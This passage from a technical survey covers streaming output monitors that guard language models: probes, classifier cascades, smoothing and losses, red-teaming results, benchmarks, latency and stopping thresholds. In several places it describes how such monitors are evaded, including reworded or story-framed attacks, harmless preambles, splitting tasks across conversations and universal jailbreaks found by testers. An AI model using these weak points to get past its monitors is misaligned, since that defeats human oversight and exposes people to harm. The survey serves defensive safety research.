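Smoothing also delays detection. If the logits jump from −2 to 4 where the harm begins, the 16-token average doesn't pass zero until the sixth harmful token. A short harmful answer such as "14 Mill Lane" could be complete by then. Much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through in the researchers' tests.

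In deployment, they replaced the 16-token average with an exponential moving average:

average after token t = α × (logit of token t) + (1 − α) × (previous average)

This needs only one stored number per conversation instead of the last 16 logits.

The second change is to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson. Exchange A goes on to give instructions for a nerve agent and is labelled 1, while exchange B stays harmless and is labelled 0. An ordinary loss weights errors equally at every token, so during the shared opening it pushes the probe's score up for A and down for B. The score that minimises the loss there is 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

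The researchers instead gave each token a weight that grows with its smoothed logit z_t:

L = Σ w_t × loss_t, where w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_s/τ)

The denominator sums over all the scored tokens in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The setting τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers used τ = 1.

Suppose the shared opening is half of each exchange, and the probe scores the second half correctly, at 0.95 in A and 0.05 in B. The table shows the average loss over the two exchanges for two possible scores on the opening.

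| Score on the shared opening | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

The ordinary loss is lower when the opening scores 0.50, while the weighted loss is lower when it scores 0.05. In exchange A, the low-scoring opening gets only about 0.3% of the weight, so calling it harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In exchange B, a score of 0.50 on the opening would be the highest in the exchange, so it would get about 95% of the weight and a large penalty. The weighted loss suits a monitor that stops responses, because a single high score is enough to interrupt a harmless answer.

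The probe can't avoid the penalty by giving every token a low score. If every token in exchange A scored 0.05, they would all have the same weight and the loss for A would be 3.0.

If half of the responses with this opening turn harmful, the 0.5 that the ordinary loss produces is the right forecast. The weighted loss makes the probe forecast less and behave more like a boundary detector, without anyone having to label the boundary. Its scores are therefore not estimates of the ideal monitor's p_t. A forecast learned from the ordinary loss would also depend on how common harmful exchanges are in the training data, and they are far more common there than in real traffic.

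The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack Anthropic's systems. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the harmless conversations in WildChat. At that setting, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks through. It did better than a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and nearly as well as one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. The combination also beat the loss that Anthropic had used for its first output-only classifier. The attacks were recorded, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

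### Escalating only the suspicious exchanges

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. The cost is

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates.

Anthropic's first cascade used a separate classifier, rather than a probe, as its first stage. This classifier was about a third the size of the second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade took 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage used 77% of that. Escalating less traffic would have saved little compute, but replacing the first stage with a probe removed most of the cascade's compute.

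| | Cascade of two separate classifiers | Cascade with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| First stage | Small internal model | Linear probe |
| Second stage | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, combined with the probe |
| Traffic escalated | About 10% | About 5.5% |
| Refusals in production traffic | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost, first Constitutional Classifiers design = 100 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
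| Red-teaming queries | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 0.88 | 0.51 |

The compute figures in the table fit this explanation. The second stage accounted for 23% of the first cascade's 27.8, or about 6.4. Reducing escalation from 10% to 5.5% lowers that to 3.5, which is the new system's total. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

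When the probe escalates an exchange, its own score still counts. The system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final logit is −0.25, so the combined score is below 0.5 even though the probe alone would give 0.88. Combining the two also improved detection in the tests on recorded attacks. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so when the probe or the classifier was wrong, the other was more likely to be right.

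Anthropic ran the system in the background on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Out of every 100,000 queries, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the full system flagged 50, or 0.05%. The second stage cleared about 99% of the queries the probe escalated. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the true false positive rate is lower if some of the 50 were real attempts at misuse. The 0.05% rate is slightly higher than the previous cascade's.

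Unlike a single strong classifier, a cascade can miss attacks that its second stage would easily catch, because attacks that get a low score from the probe never reach that stage. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage stops 95% of those, the system stops only about 90%. Attackers can concentrate on fooling the probe, so results on ordinary harmful requests may be a poor guide to how well a cascade holds up under attack.

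### What the red-teaming showed

Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability. It took 30 hours to find, and no attack worked on all eight test questions.

One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems. At the previous cascade's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the rate of Anthropic's older design, which used separate classifiers for requests and responses, that chance would be about 12%. The results are good evidence that the probe greatly reduced the compute the system needs without making it much easier to break, but weak evidence that it made the system more robust.

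The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on who is looking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two separate classifiers, but according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no comparable result for the system with the probe. Testers in the same kind of programme found no universal jailbreak for that system, but such a programme had missed them before, so experts might still find one.

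### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's 2025 system card (safety report) for ChatGPT agent describes a cascade that begins with a fast classifier, which decides only whether text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model judges which category of biological threat the text belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. The system checks user messages, results from external tools and the final output.

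A topic filter doesn't need to distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist. An attacker who rewords a question about a pathogen to sound innocent still has to hide that it is about biology. But the filter sends a lot of ordinary biology to the second stage, which takes more compute. A code or riddle that disguises the subject can also get past the filter, whereas Anthropic's first stage is trained to detect attacks, including coded ones.

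OpenAI set the topic filter to catch at least 95% of biology. In testing, it had 96% recall and 74% precision. The reasoning monitor had 84% recall and 65% precision on a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The product of the two recalls, about 80%, would be a misleading estimate of the full system's recall because the test sets were so different.

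OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) introduced probes, which it calls "activation classifiers", for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. Some help the older topic classifiers filter by topic, and a flag from any of these classifiers sends the text to the reasoning monitor. Other probes detect signs that the model may be about to write something harmful. When one of these fires, the system pauses the stream while a separate check judges the content, then either blocks the response or lets it continue. A false alarm from the probe therefore delays the response rather than blocking it.

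OpenAI reports recall for the full system on difficult examples that experts had checked:

| | Requests | Responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Overall recall is higher than recall at either stage alone, which suggests that checking at both catches some cases that a single check would miss. The gain is much smaller in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives no false positive rates for these tests, so readers can't tell how many harmless conversations the system stopped to reach this recall. It says the new safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before and can hinder honest users.

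In every round of testing before launch, the UK AI Security Institute still broke the combined safeguards with universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often found within hours. Its testers could read the reasoning monitor's chain of thought and exact policy, which ordinary attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to block the attacks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company kept the same design for its next flagship model in September.

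### Google DeepMind's probes for very long requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can be about a million tokens long. The researchers built test prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens by surrounding requests with code from public repositories.

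Averaging the probe's scores across all tokens fails on prompts this long. If 50 harmful tokens each have a logit of 10 and 900,000 harmless ones each have a logit of −1, the average is still about −1.0. Taking the highest score instead avoids this problem but causes more false positives, because a single misclassified token among hundreds of thousands can flag a harmless prompt. One probe scored this way flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

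The researchers chose a probe that averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The probe is nonlinear because a small neural network first transforms the activations, and learned weights determine how much each token counts within its window. In the table, an attention probe uses such weights across the whole prompt at once.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed after rewording |
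|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Chosen probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The researchers trained all of these probes on short prompts only. An attention probe also trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train. Changing how the probe combines its scores achieved most of that improvement much more cheaply.

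The linear probe scored by its highest moving average, which had worked well for Cunningham and colleagues, missed few attacks of any kind. But it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so part of its low miss rate came from flagging too much. Cybersecurity is especially hard for a probe because attackers and defenders ask such similar questions.

Kramár and colleagues combined the errors on all their test sets into a weighted average, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The chosen probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. They also built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the cases in between to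 a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlap.

The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users, but it did not solve deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

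### Where probes fall short

A probe needs the guarded model's activations. The company that runs the model has them, and so does anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. A business that uses a model only through its developer's servers normally receives just the text, so it has to use a separate classifier or rely on the developer's probes.

Each probe is also tied to one model. The same activation can have a different meaning in another model, or in a new version of the same one, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each. Training a linear probe takes little compute, and Anthropic's needed only a quarter of the available exchanges. But for every new model, developers must also choose new thresholds and test again for false alarms and attacks. A separate classifier can guard several models, although its accuracy may vary between them.

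False alarms can also fall mostly on particular users. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though the researchers had set them all to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. Chemists and biologists may therefore face frequent interruptions even when the average false-alarm rate is low. In the cascade, the second stage can clear many of these cases, but a probe that blocked responses on its own would lack that safeguard.

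Summary scores can hide a similar problem. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* gives the example of a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier that had a high AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Many published probe results are averages like AUROC, but an operator who screens all traffic needs to know how a probe performs when false alarms are rare.

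Researchers disagree about how easily attackers can fool a probe. Anthropic argues that changing a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking it into a harmful answer. One reason to believe this is that the model has to work out what a disguised request means before answering it, and a probe may be able to detect that meaning. But an attacker only has to change the weighted sum that the probe computes, not everything the model represents. The high miss rate on Google's reworded attacks shows that ordinary language can sometimes do this, at least before the model begins to answer.

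## How early harm shows, and harm that shows only late

A streaming monitor can prevent harm only if it finds evidence before the harmful part of the response is complete. Several experiments suggest that the evidence usually comes early. But in most of them the harm also comes early, so we can learn little from them about responses that start harmlessly and turn dangerous later.

### What the first third of a response reveals

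Mishra and colleagues gave their five fine-tuned classifiers the request and between 0% and 100% of the response, in steps of 10%. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had with the full response. For four of the five, most of the improvement came in the first 10% of the response. Llama Guard 3 improved the most, from almost zero with the request alone to about 0.78 with 30% of the response.

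The request explains part of this result. The other four classifiers reached 55% to 72% of their final AUPRC before the model wrote anything. The labels also favour early detection, because the judge had to decide whether the response complied with a malicious intent. The model's opening words often show this, as in "Sure! Here is how" or "I can't help with".

*From Judgment to Interference* reports similarly early detection, with its monitor stopping harmful responses after 18% of the text on average. But a percentage can make detection sound earlier than it is. In a 600-token response, 30% is 180 tokens, or about 135 words, which is enough for a harmful answer. The length of the excerpts in the experiment could also have hinted at the outcome, because 10% of a short refusal might be a few words, while 10% of a long harmful answer might be several sentences. A live monitor would not have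 that hint, because the final length isn't known until the response is complete.

Mishra and colleagues did not run a complete monitor that decides at each check whether to stop the response. Their results therefore don't show how many harmless responses such a monitor would interrupt, how many harmful ones it would miss, or how much harmful text the model would write before being stopped. However, the five classifiers were trained only on complete responses, and training them on prefixes might improve their early scores.

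### What gets out before the stop

Sharma and colleagues tested more directly what a user would see. They ran their request classifier and output-only classifier on 10,000 complete responses to jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, and the two together blocked 96.7% of the attempts. When the output-only classifier alone had caught the attack, the researchers cut the response at the first token whose score passed the threshold. A language model then compared the text before the cut with an answer from a model without safety training. It classified 117 of the shortened responses as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

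Late stops must make up a higher share of the output-only classifier's catches, because the request classifier stopped many attempts first. If the output-only classifier stopped 2,000 attempts, for example, about 6% of those stops would have come too late. The system also let 330 attempts through completely, so the 117 late stops increased the number of possible leaks by about a third.

The judge may have missed smaller leaks. It compared each fragment with a full answer, so a fragment with one useful detail could have passed as harmless. That standard is reasonable for chemical weapons, where a user needs many correct details, but it would be too lenient for a stranger's address.

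Even a short delay in stopping a flagged response can matter. In the same project, an implementation error during red-teaming of the early prototype let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output-only classifier had flagged a response. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced the success to this error.

### Where harm begins in the test sets

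Kavumba and colleagues found that in 91% of the cases in the Qwen team's timing test, harm appears in the first sentence. Only about 73 responses turn harmful later. In the first-sentence cases, early detection may only mean recognising that the model has agreed to a harmful request. That is useful, but it is a different task from noticing a change in the middle of a response.

Training data is also biased toward responses that turn harmful early. Lenin and colleagues found this in their original responses, and *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, reports that most harmful responses in existing safety data sets turn harmful near the start.

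Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that how early harm shows varies widely between benchmarks. The table shows the share of harmful responses that two models had flagged after one and six of the study's "sentences", which average about 10 tokens. GPT-5.5 is a general model that was instructed to classify but not specially trained to do so.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, after 1 | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, after 6 | GPT-5.5, after 1 | GPT-5.5, after 6 |
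|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 76.5% | 97.7% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| XSTest | 74.4% | 94.9% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| BeaverTails | 64.6% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 92.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 33.8% | 67.3% | 23.4% | 72.6% |
| StreamSafe | 25.7% | 90.9% | 19.1% | 88.8% |

On Safe-RLHF, both models flagged more than three-quarters of the harmful responses after about 10 tokens. On StreamSafe, where responses include reasoning before the answer, they flagged a quarter or less at that point but about 90% after six pieces. On WildGuardTest, which includes many jailbreaks, they still missed roughly 30% of the harmful responses after six pieces. The harm in those responses may come later or be harder to recognise.

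These figures also depend on how readily a model flags anything. GPT-5.5 flagged 29% of the harmless Safe-RLHF responses at some point, but only 7% of the harmless StreamSafe ones. Some of its early catches on Safe-RLHF may therefore come from a tendency to flag responses whether or not they are harmful.

*NExT-Guard* tests whether monitors stop responses too early. People marked the first harmful token in 300 responses, and the paper compares those positions with where each monitor first raised an alarm, measured as a fraction of the response's length. Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor raised their first alarm near the beginning much more often than harm began there. The paper attributes this to the monitors overreacting to isolated keywords.

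Their own monitor followed the human marks more closely. It starts from a classifier trained on complete text and uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features. The researchers rank each feature j by how much its activation differs between harmful and harmless examples:

s_j = (mean in harmful examples − mean in harmless examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

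The monitor typically uses the top 32 features. At each token, it multiplies each feature's activation by s_j, adds the results, and stops the response if the total passes a threshold. This method doesn't require anyone to label where harm begins.

The comparison is limited because the researchers chose responses in which the harm was easy to locate. They also compared overall distributions, so a monitor could match the distribution of human marks and still stop many individual responses in the wrong place. Since all 300 responses were harmful, the test cannot distinguish an overreaction from a correct forecast. That would require harmless responses that begin the same way.

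A fair comparison of timing also requires every monitor to read the same text. *AERIC* therefore lets the guarded model finish each response, then replays it to every monitor and records when each would first have stopped it. It runs classifiers built for complete text only once every eight tokens, so they can react up to seven tokens later than a monitor that scores every token.

### A harmless opening before a harmful part

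Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. The model begins with a paragraph on the law and another on how locks work, then either recommends a locksmith or gives instructions for that door. If 30 out of 100 responses with this opening go on to give the instructions, an ideal monitor's estimate p_t is 0.30 at the end of the opening. The estimate moves towards 0 or 1 only when the model starts to write the next part. A better classifier could not predict the outcome better at that point, because the model has not yet sampled the tokens that decide it.

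In all 332 matched pairs that Lenin and colleagues used to test their classifier, the harmful response turns harmful partway through. Before the researchers corrected its training, the classifier flagged both responses in 45.8% of pairs, neither in 40.4% and only the harmful one in the rest.

On the harmful responses, the classifier's first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began. This is weak evidence that it predicted the harm, because it flagged 46% of the safe responses as well as about 60% of the harmful ones. Most of its alarms must have been reactions to the request. An intermediate version did the same on public benchmarks, where more than a third of its false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response, before there was much to judge.

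In one round of experiments, Lenin and colleagues compared a classifier fine-tuned to remove the habit with an average of that classifier and the original, the kind of model they released. The fine-tuned classifier scored 72.6% on onset recall, their measure of how well a classifier catches harm that starts mid-response, and the average scored 47.6%. But the average had the higher F1 on six public benchmarks, 81.0 against 76.3. These benchmarks contain little late harm, so an operator who picks a classifier by its benchmark score may pick one that is worse at catching it.

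Attackers can exploit this weakness. An earlier model in the same series missed harmful responses that began with a single sentence of refusal. Mishra and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knew when their proposed monitor checks a response could ask for a harmless preamble long enough to pass the first check.

SingStreamBench, the benchmark introduced in *SingProbe Technical Report*, contains several kinds of harmless opening. Its core set has 210 responses that people checked by hand, and a larger set has 2,428. The researchers started with requests and responses from existing data sets and kept only those whose labels three language models confirmed. They then created variations:

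- a harmful request with a refusal
- a harmless opening that continues harmlessly
- background information or a disclaimer in front of a harmful response
- background text in front of the request
- several questions in one request, only one of them harmful

To find where the harm begins, a language model judges all the text so far after each sentence of the response. The boundary is the start of the sentence that first makes the text harmful.

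The researchers measured how well monitors rank tokens from harmful parts above tokens from harmless parts. The table gives the AUROC on this benchmark and on FineHarm, the data set used to train the Streaming Content Monitor. The three probes read the same guarded model and learned from the same data, but with different losses.

| Monitor | FineHarm | SingStreamBench, 210 responses | SingStreamBench, 2,428 responses |
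|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.845 |
| Probe, equal weight on every token | 0.947 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| Probe, Anthropic's weighted loss | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| SingProbe | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.929 |

All four monitors score within 0.01 of each other on FineHarm, but they differ by up to 0.09 on SingStreamBench. Anthropic's loss, which gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, clearly beat equal weighting of all tokens on SingStreamBench. This supports the idea that Anthropic's loss trains a probe not to flag harmless openings. SingProbe uses a similar loss but keeps the weights nearly equal until the probe's scores have spread out. The two weighted losses are too close to rank, since each leads on one version of the benchmark.

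Qwen3Guard-Stream's lower scores are harder to interpret, because it was trained on different data and Ant Group designed both SingProbe and the benchmark. Scores on FineHarm are also uncertain, because the Ant Group researchers found many errors when they checked its token labels by hand.

Tests of this kind reward a monitor for detecting where harmful text begins. They label every token of a harmless opening as harmless, even if the guarded model would usually continue with something dangerous. A forecaster that correctly gave the lock example 0.30 throughout the opening could lose points for it. The researchers also wrote many of the openings separately from the harmful text. The test therefore measures whether a monitor notices the change, but not how often the opening of a real model's response indicates what comes next.

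### Steps that are harmful only in combination

Suppose a user asks for a profile of a local nurse. The model writes that she works at the hospital on Park Road, two paragraphs later that her shift ends at eleven, and finally that she walks home alone along the canal. Each fact might be harmless by itself, but a stalker who had all three would know where to wait for her.

An ideal monitor would take the earlier facts into account, so its estimate would rise with each new one. The estimate might stay low until the second fact if the user asked for a short biography, but it would be high from the start if the user asked when she is alone.

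A real classifier can miss the combination even if it judges every sentence correctly. Chen and colleagues recovered some of the recall lost in long texts by scoring each chunk separately, but chunking would separate the nurse's workplace from her route home. SingStreamBench's labelling method suits this problem better because it judges all the text so far. It would probably place the boundary at the third fact, or perhaps the second.

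If a monitor stops a response at the boundary, the user still has the earlier facts. Whether that matters depends on how much the user needs the missing part. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a scientific process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with full instructions, 50% with half the detail and 5% with less. With full instructions for all ten steps, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the monitor cuts off the last three steps, the chance falls to 0.95⁷ × 0.05³, or less than 0.01%.

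The real drop would be smaller, because the user could ask again or look up the missing steps. Still, the calculation shows why stopping a long procedure can help even late in the response. But stopping a response achieves nothing once an address is on the screen.

None of the benchmarks described above reports separate results for harm that arises only from a combination, so their scores cannot show how well monitors detect it. Such harm is a realistic concern because some of Anthropic's red-teamers broke harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. If an attacker puts each part in a different conversation, a monitor that reads one response at a time cannot combine them.

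### Text whose meaning comes later

A response might list five treatments for snakebite, including cutting the wound and sucking out the venom. The list is part of a useful warning if the next sentence is "All five are myths, and some can kill", but it is dangerous advice if the next sentence is "Start with whichever is quickest".

After the list, an ideal monitor's estimate is the share of likely continuations that recommend the treatments. The request may already determine this, for example if the user asked about common myths. Otherwise the estimate might stay near 0.5 until the next sentence. A single boundary describes such a response poorly, because the words that make the instructions dangerous come after the instructions themselves.

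A later passage can also reveal that harmless-looking text was harmful, such as by giving the key to a private code. If the user told the model to put the key at the end, an ideal monitor that reads the request would predict that the key is coming. A monitor that reads only the response might detect nothing suspicious until the last line. If the monitor checks that line before the user sees it, the system can withhold the key, but the user may still be able to decode the text if the code is easy to guess.

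Wang and colleagues argue that missing context causes many wrongful refusals, and their results allow a rough check of this claim. They compared classifiers from the Qwen3Guard family on jailbreaks and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, with GPT-4o as the guarded model.

| Classifier | What it reads | Harmless requests refused | Jailbreaks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | Response as it grows | 28.4% | 17.2% |
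| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | Request and complete response | 17.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | Response as it grows | 11.4% | 24.0% |

At 0.6 billion parameters, the classifier that read the complete response caused fewer wrongful refusals than the streaming classifier but let more jailbreaks through, so it may just have been less strict. The 8-billion-parameter streaming classifier did better than the small complete-text classifier on both measures, without waiting for the response to finish. Many of the small streaming classifier's mistakes therefore probably came from misreading text it already had.

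These averages cover all kinds of sensitive requests, and in most of them the meaning may be clear from the start. Measuring the effect of later text would require pairs of responses that share an alarming passage and differ only in what follows it. SingStreamBench instead pairs responses that share a harmless passage.

### One bad element in a long document or program

Suppose a model writes a 600-line program, and one line sends the user's passwords to an outside server. Let 10% of such programs contain a bad line, which is equally likely to be anywhere. An ideal monitor starts at 0.10. After 300 clean lines, its estimate is

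(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.053

The monitor's estimate of the probability that the program is unsafe falls with each clean line, reaching 0.002 after 590. If the bad line then appears, the estimate jumps to 1.

Nothing before the bad line gives warning, because the other lines are the same in good and bad programs. With 30% of the text, an ideal monitor would have identified only 30% of the bad programs. The early detection that Mishra and colleagues measured depends on informative openings, so it would not carry over to this case. Real programs may give more warning. For example, code that collects passwords for no apparent reason would raise the monitor's estimate before any line sends them away.

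The monitor must therefore stay accurate to the end, and length makes that harder. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers overlook short harmful passages in long neutral text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) sets out a more detailed test with toxic, offensive and hateful text. It varies the length of the input, the share and position of the harmful text, and whether the harm is explicit or implied. Both studies place existing text in a long input. The same design could be used to test streaming monitors on long responses, recording how soon after the harmful passage each monitor reacts.

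Some classifiers can also read only a limited length of text. Lenin and colleagues trained theirs on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, the classifier scores one window at the start and another at the end, because attackers could hide harmful text from a classifier that read only one of them. The two windows together cover about twice the training length, so harmful text in the middle of a much longer response could fall outside both, unless the second window moves forward as the model writes.

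For code, the evidence in these studies is mostly about false alarms. *SingProbe Technical Report* tested its probe on five sets of ordinary tasks, including mathematics and short programming problems. One version flagged 0.01% of the responses on average, so the probe is unlikely to interrupt a programmer needlessly. The test contained no deliberately harmful programs, so it cannot show whether the probe would detect a single malicious line.

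## Delay, wrongful interruption and when to stop

Evidence of harm can come late in a response, so the safest design is to check the whole response before showing any of it, but then the user has to wait while the model writes. An operator who shows text sooner has to either accept that users will see more harmful text or stop more responses on incomplete evidence.

### How long the user waits

Suppose a model writes an 800-token response at 50 tokens a second, which takes 16 seconds.

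| Design | First text appears after | Last text appears after | Harmful text the user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the whole response | 16 s plus the check | 16 s plus the check | Only what the monitor misses |
| Always hide the newest 40 tokens | 0.8 s plus the check | 16 s plus the check | None, if the monitor reacts within 40 tokens |
| Hold back only the first 40 tokens | 0.8 s plus the check | 16 s | Anything after the first 40 tokens, until the monitor reacts |
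| Show every token at once | 0.02 s | 16 s | Everything up to the stop |

People read about four words a second, so 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, take two and a half minutes to read. With 40 hidden tokens, the user notices the wait at the start and then rarely catches up with the text. A program that needs the complete answer waits 16 seconds in any case, so holding everything back adds only the time for the check.

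Checking a text can take less time than writing a token. Kavumba and colleagues timed seven versions of StreamGuard, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, on texts that were already more than 1,000 tokens long. Each check took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds. On the same type of processor, Llama 3 8B took 9.8 milliseconds to write a token, and the 70-billion-parameter version took 99.2 milliseconds on two processors. At 50 tokens a second, a new token appears every 20 milliseconds, so all seven versions would finish each check before the next one.

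If a check takes longer than a token, more text reaches the user before the stop takes effect. With r for the duration of a check and g for the time per token, the number of extra tokens is about

max(0, ⌈r/g⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose the classifier runs on a distant server and the network adds 60 milliseconds to a 10-millisecond check. Then r/g is 70/20 = 3.5, and three extra tokens get out. The formula starts counting after the token that triggered the stop, which may already be on the screen. It also uses averages. StreamGuard 8B takes 97% as long for a check as Llama 3 8B takes for a token, so with that pair a slightly slow check could let another token through.

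A hidden buffer makes this delay harmless and gives the monitor time to score more tokens before deciding. In the earlier example of Anthropic's smoothing, the average score crossed the threshold only at the sixth harmful token. With 40 hidden tokens, the user would see none of the six. SentGuard hides one short "sentence" at a time, which gives a similar benefit with about 0.2 seconds of delay but leaves only about 10 tokens in which to react.

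### How false alarms add up

If a monitor checks every token of the 800-token response, and each check wrongly fires with probability 0.0001, independently of the others, the share of harmless responses that it cuts off is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^800 = 0.077

or 7.7%. To keep this share down to 0.1%, each check could misfire only about once in 800,000 times. Checking every 40 tokens would reduce the number of checks to 20 and the share to 0.2%.

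In practice, errors are correlated, because consecutive prefixes differ by only one token. A classifier that mistakes a scene in a crime novel for a real plan at token 300 will probably make the same mistake at token 301. At 0.0001 errors per check, a harmless response contains 0.08 wrong flags on average. If these come in runs of 40, only 0.08/40, or 0.2%, of responses contain a run. If the classifier misreads a response either throughout or not at all, only 0.01% of responses are wrongly flagged. The error rate per token is therefore a poor predictor of how many users a monitor will interrupt.

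Correlation between errors also determines which remedies work. If errors were independent, the two-in-a-row rule of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream would reduce the 7.7% to less than 0.001%, but the rule has almost no effect on runs of 40 wrong flags. Smoothing likewise removes a brief spike at an alarming word, but not a misreading that lasts for a paragraph.

Operators can set the threshold on whole responses so that they don't have to guess how errors are related. They run the complete monitor, including any smoothing, on a large sample of harmless responses and record the highest score in each. If they accept wrongful stops in 0.1% of harmless responses, they choose the threshold that only 0.1% of these scores exceed. Anthropic calibrated its classifiers to a similar target on public chatbot conversations. The sample has to be large because only one response in a sample of 1,000 would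 exceed the threshold. A sample of 100,000 would have 100, which makes the threshold more reliable. The threshold suits only traffic similar to the sample. If responses become longer or more users ask about chemistry, wrongful stops will probably become more common.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% per response can be too high for an agent. If a job takes 1,000 responses and errors are independent across them, the monitor will wrongly interrupt about 63% of harmless jobs.

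### When to stop

How many false alarms an operator should accept depends on what they cost. Let L be the loss from harm that the monitor lets through and C the cost of stopping a harmless response. (In the earlier calculation about blocking requests, C stood for the ratio between the two.) If the probability of harm is p, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and letting the response continue has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is cheaper when

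p > C / (C + L)

If letting harm through is as bad as a wrongful stop, the monitor should stop a response when the probability of harm exceeds 0.5. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1, and if it is 999 times as bad, to 0.001. StreamGuard's fixed threshold of 0.5 would therefore suit only an operator who considers both mistakes equally bad, assuming that its scores are accurate probabilities. If they are not, the operator can correct them using past cases. For example, if one in five responses that scored 0.6 turned out to be harmful, a score of 0.6 should count as 0.2.

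L includes only the harm that stopping can still prevent. The threshold for stopping therefore rises to nearly 1 once a stranger's address is on the screen. If the response is a ten-step procedure, the threshold can stay low until the last few steps.

C depends on what the user gets instead of the response. It is higher for an empty screen than for an answer from a slightly weaker model. When L is much larger than C, the threshold is roughly C/L, so dividing C by ten divides the threshold by about ten. An operator with a good substitute can therefore reasonably stop many more harmless responses.

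### What waiting for more text is worth

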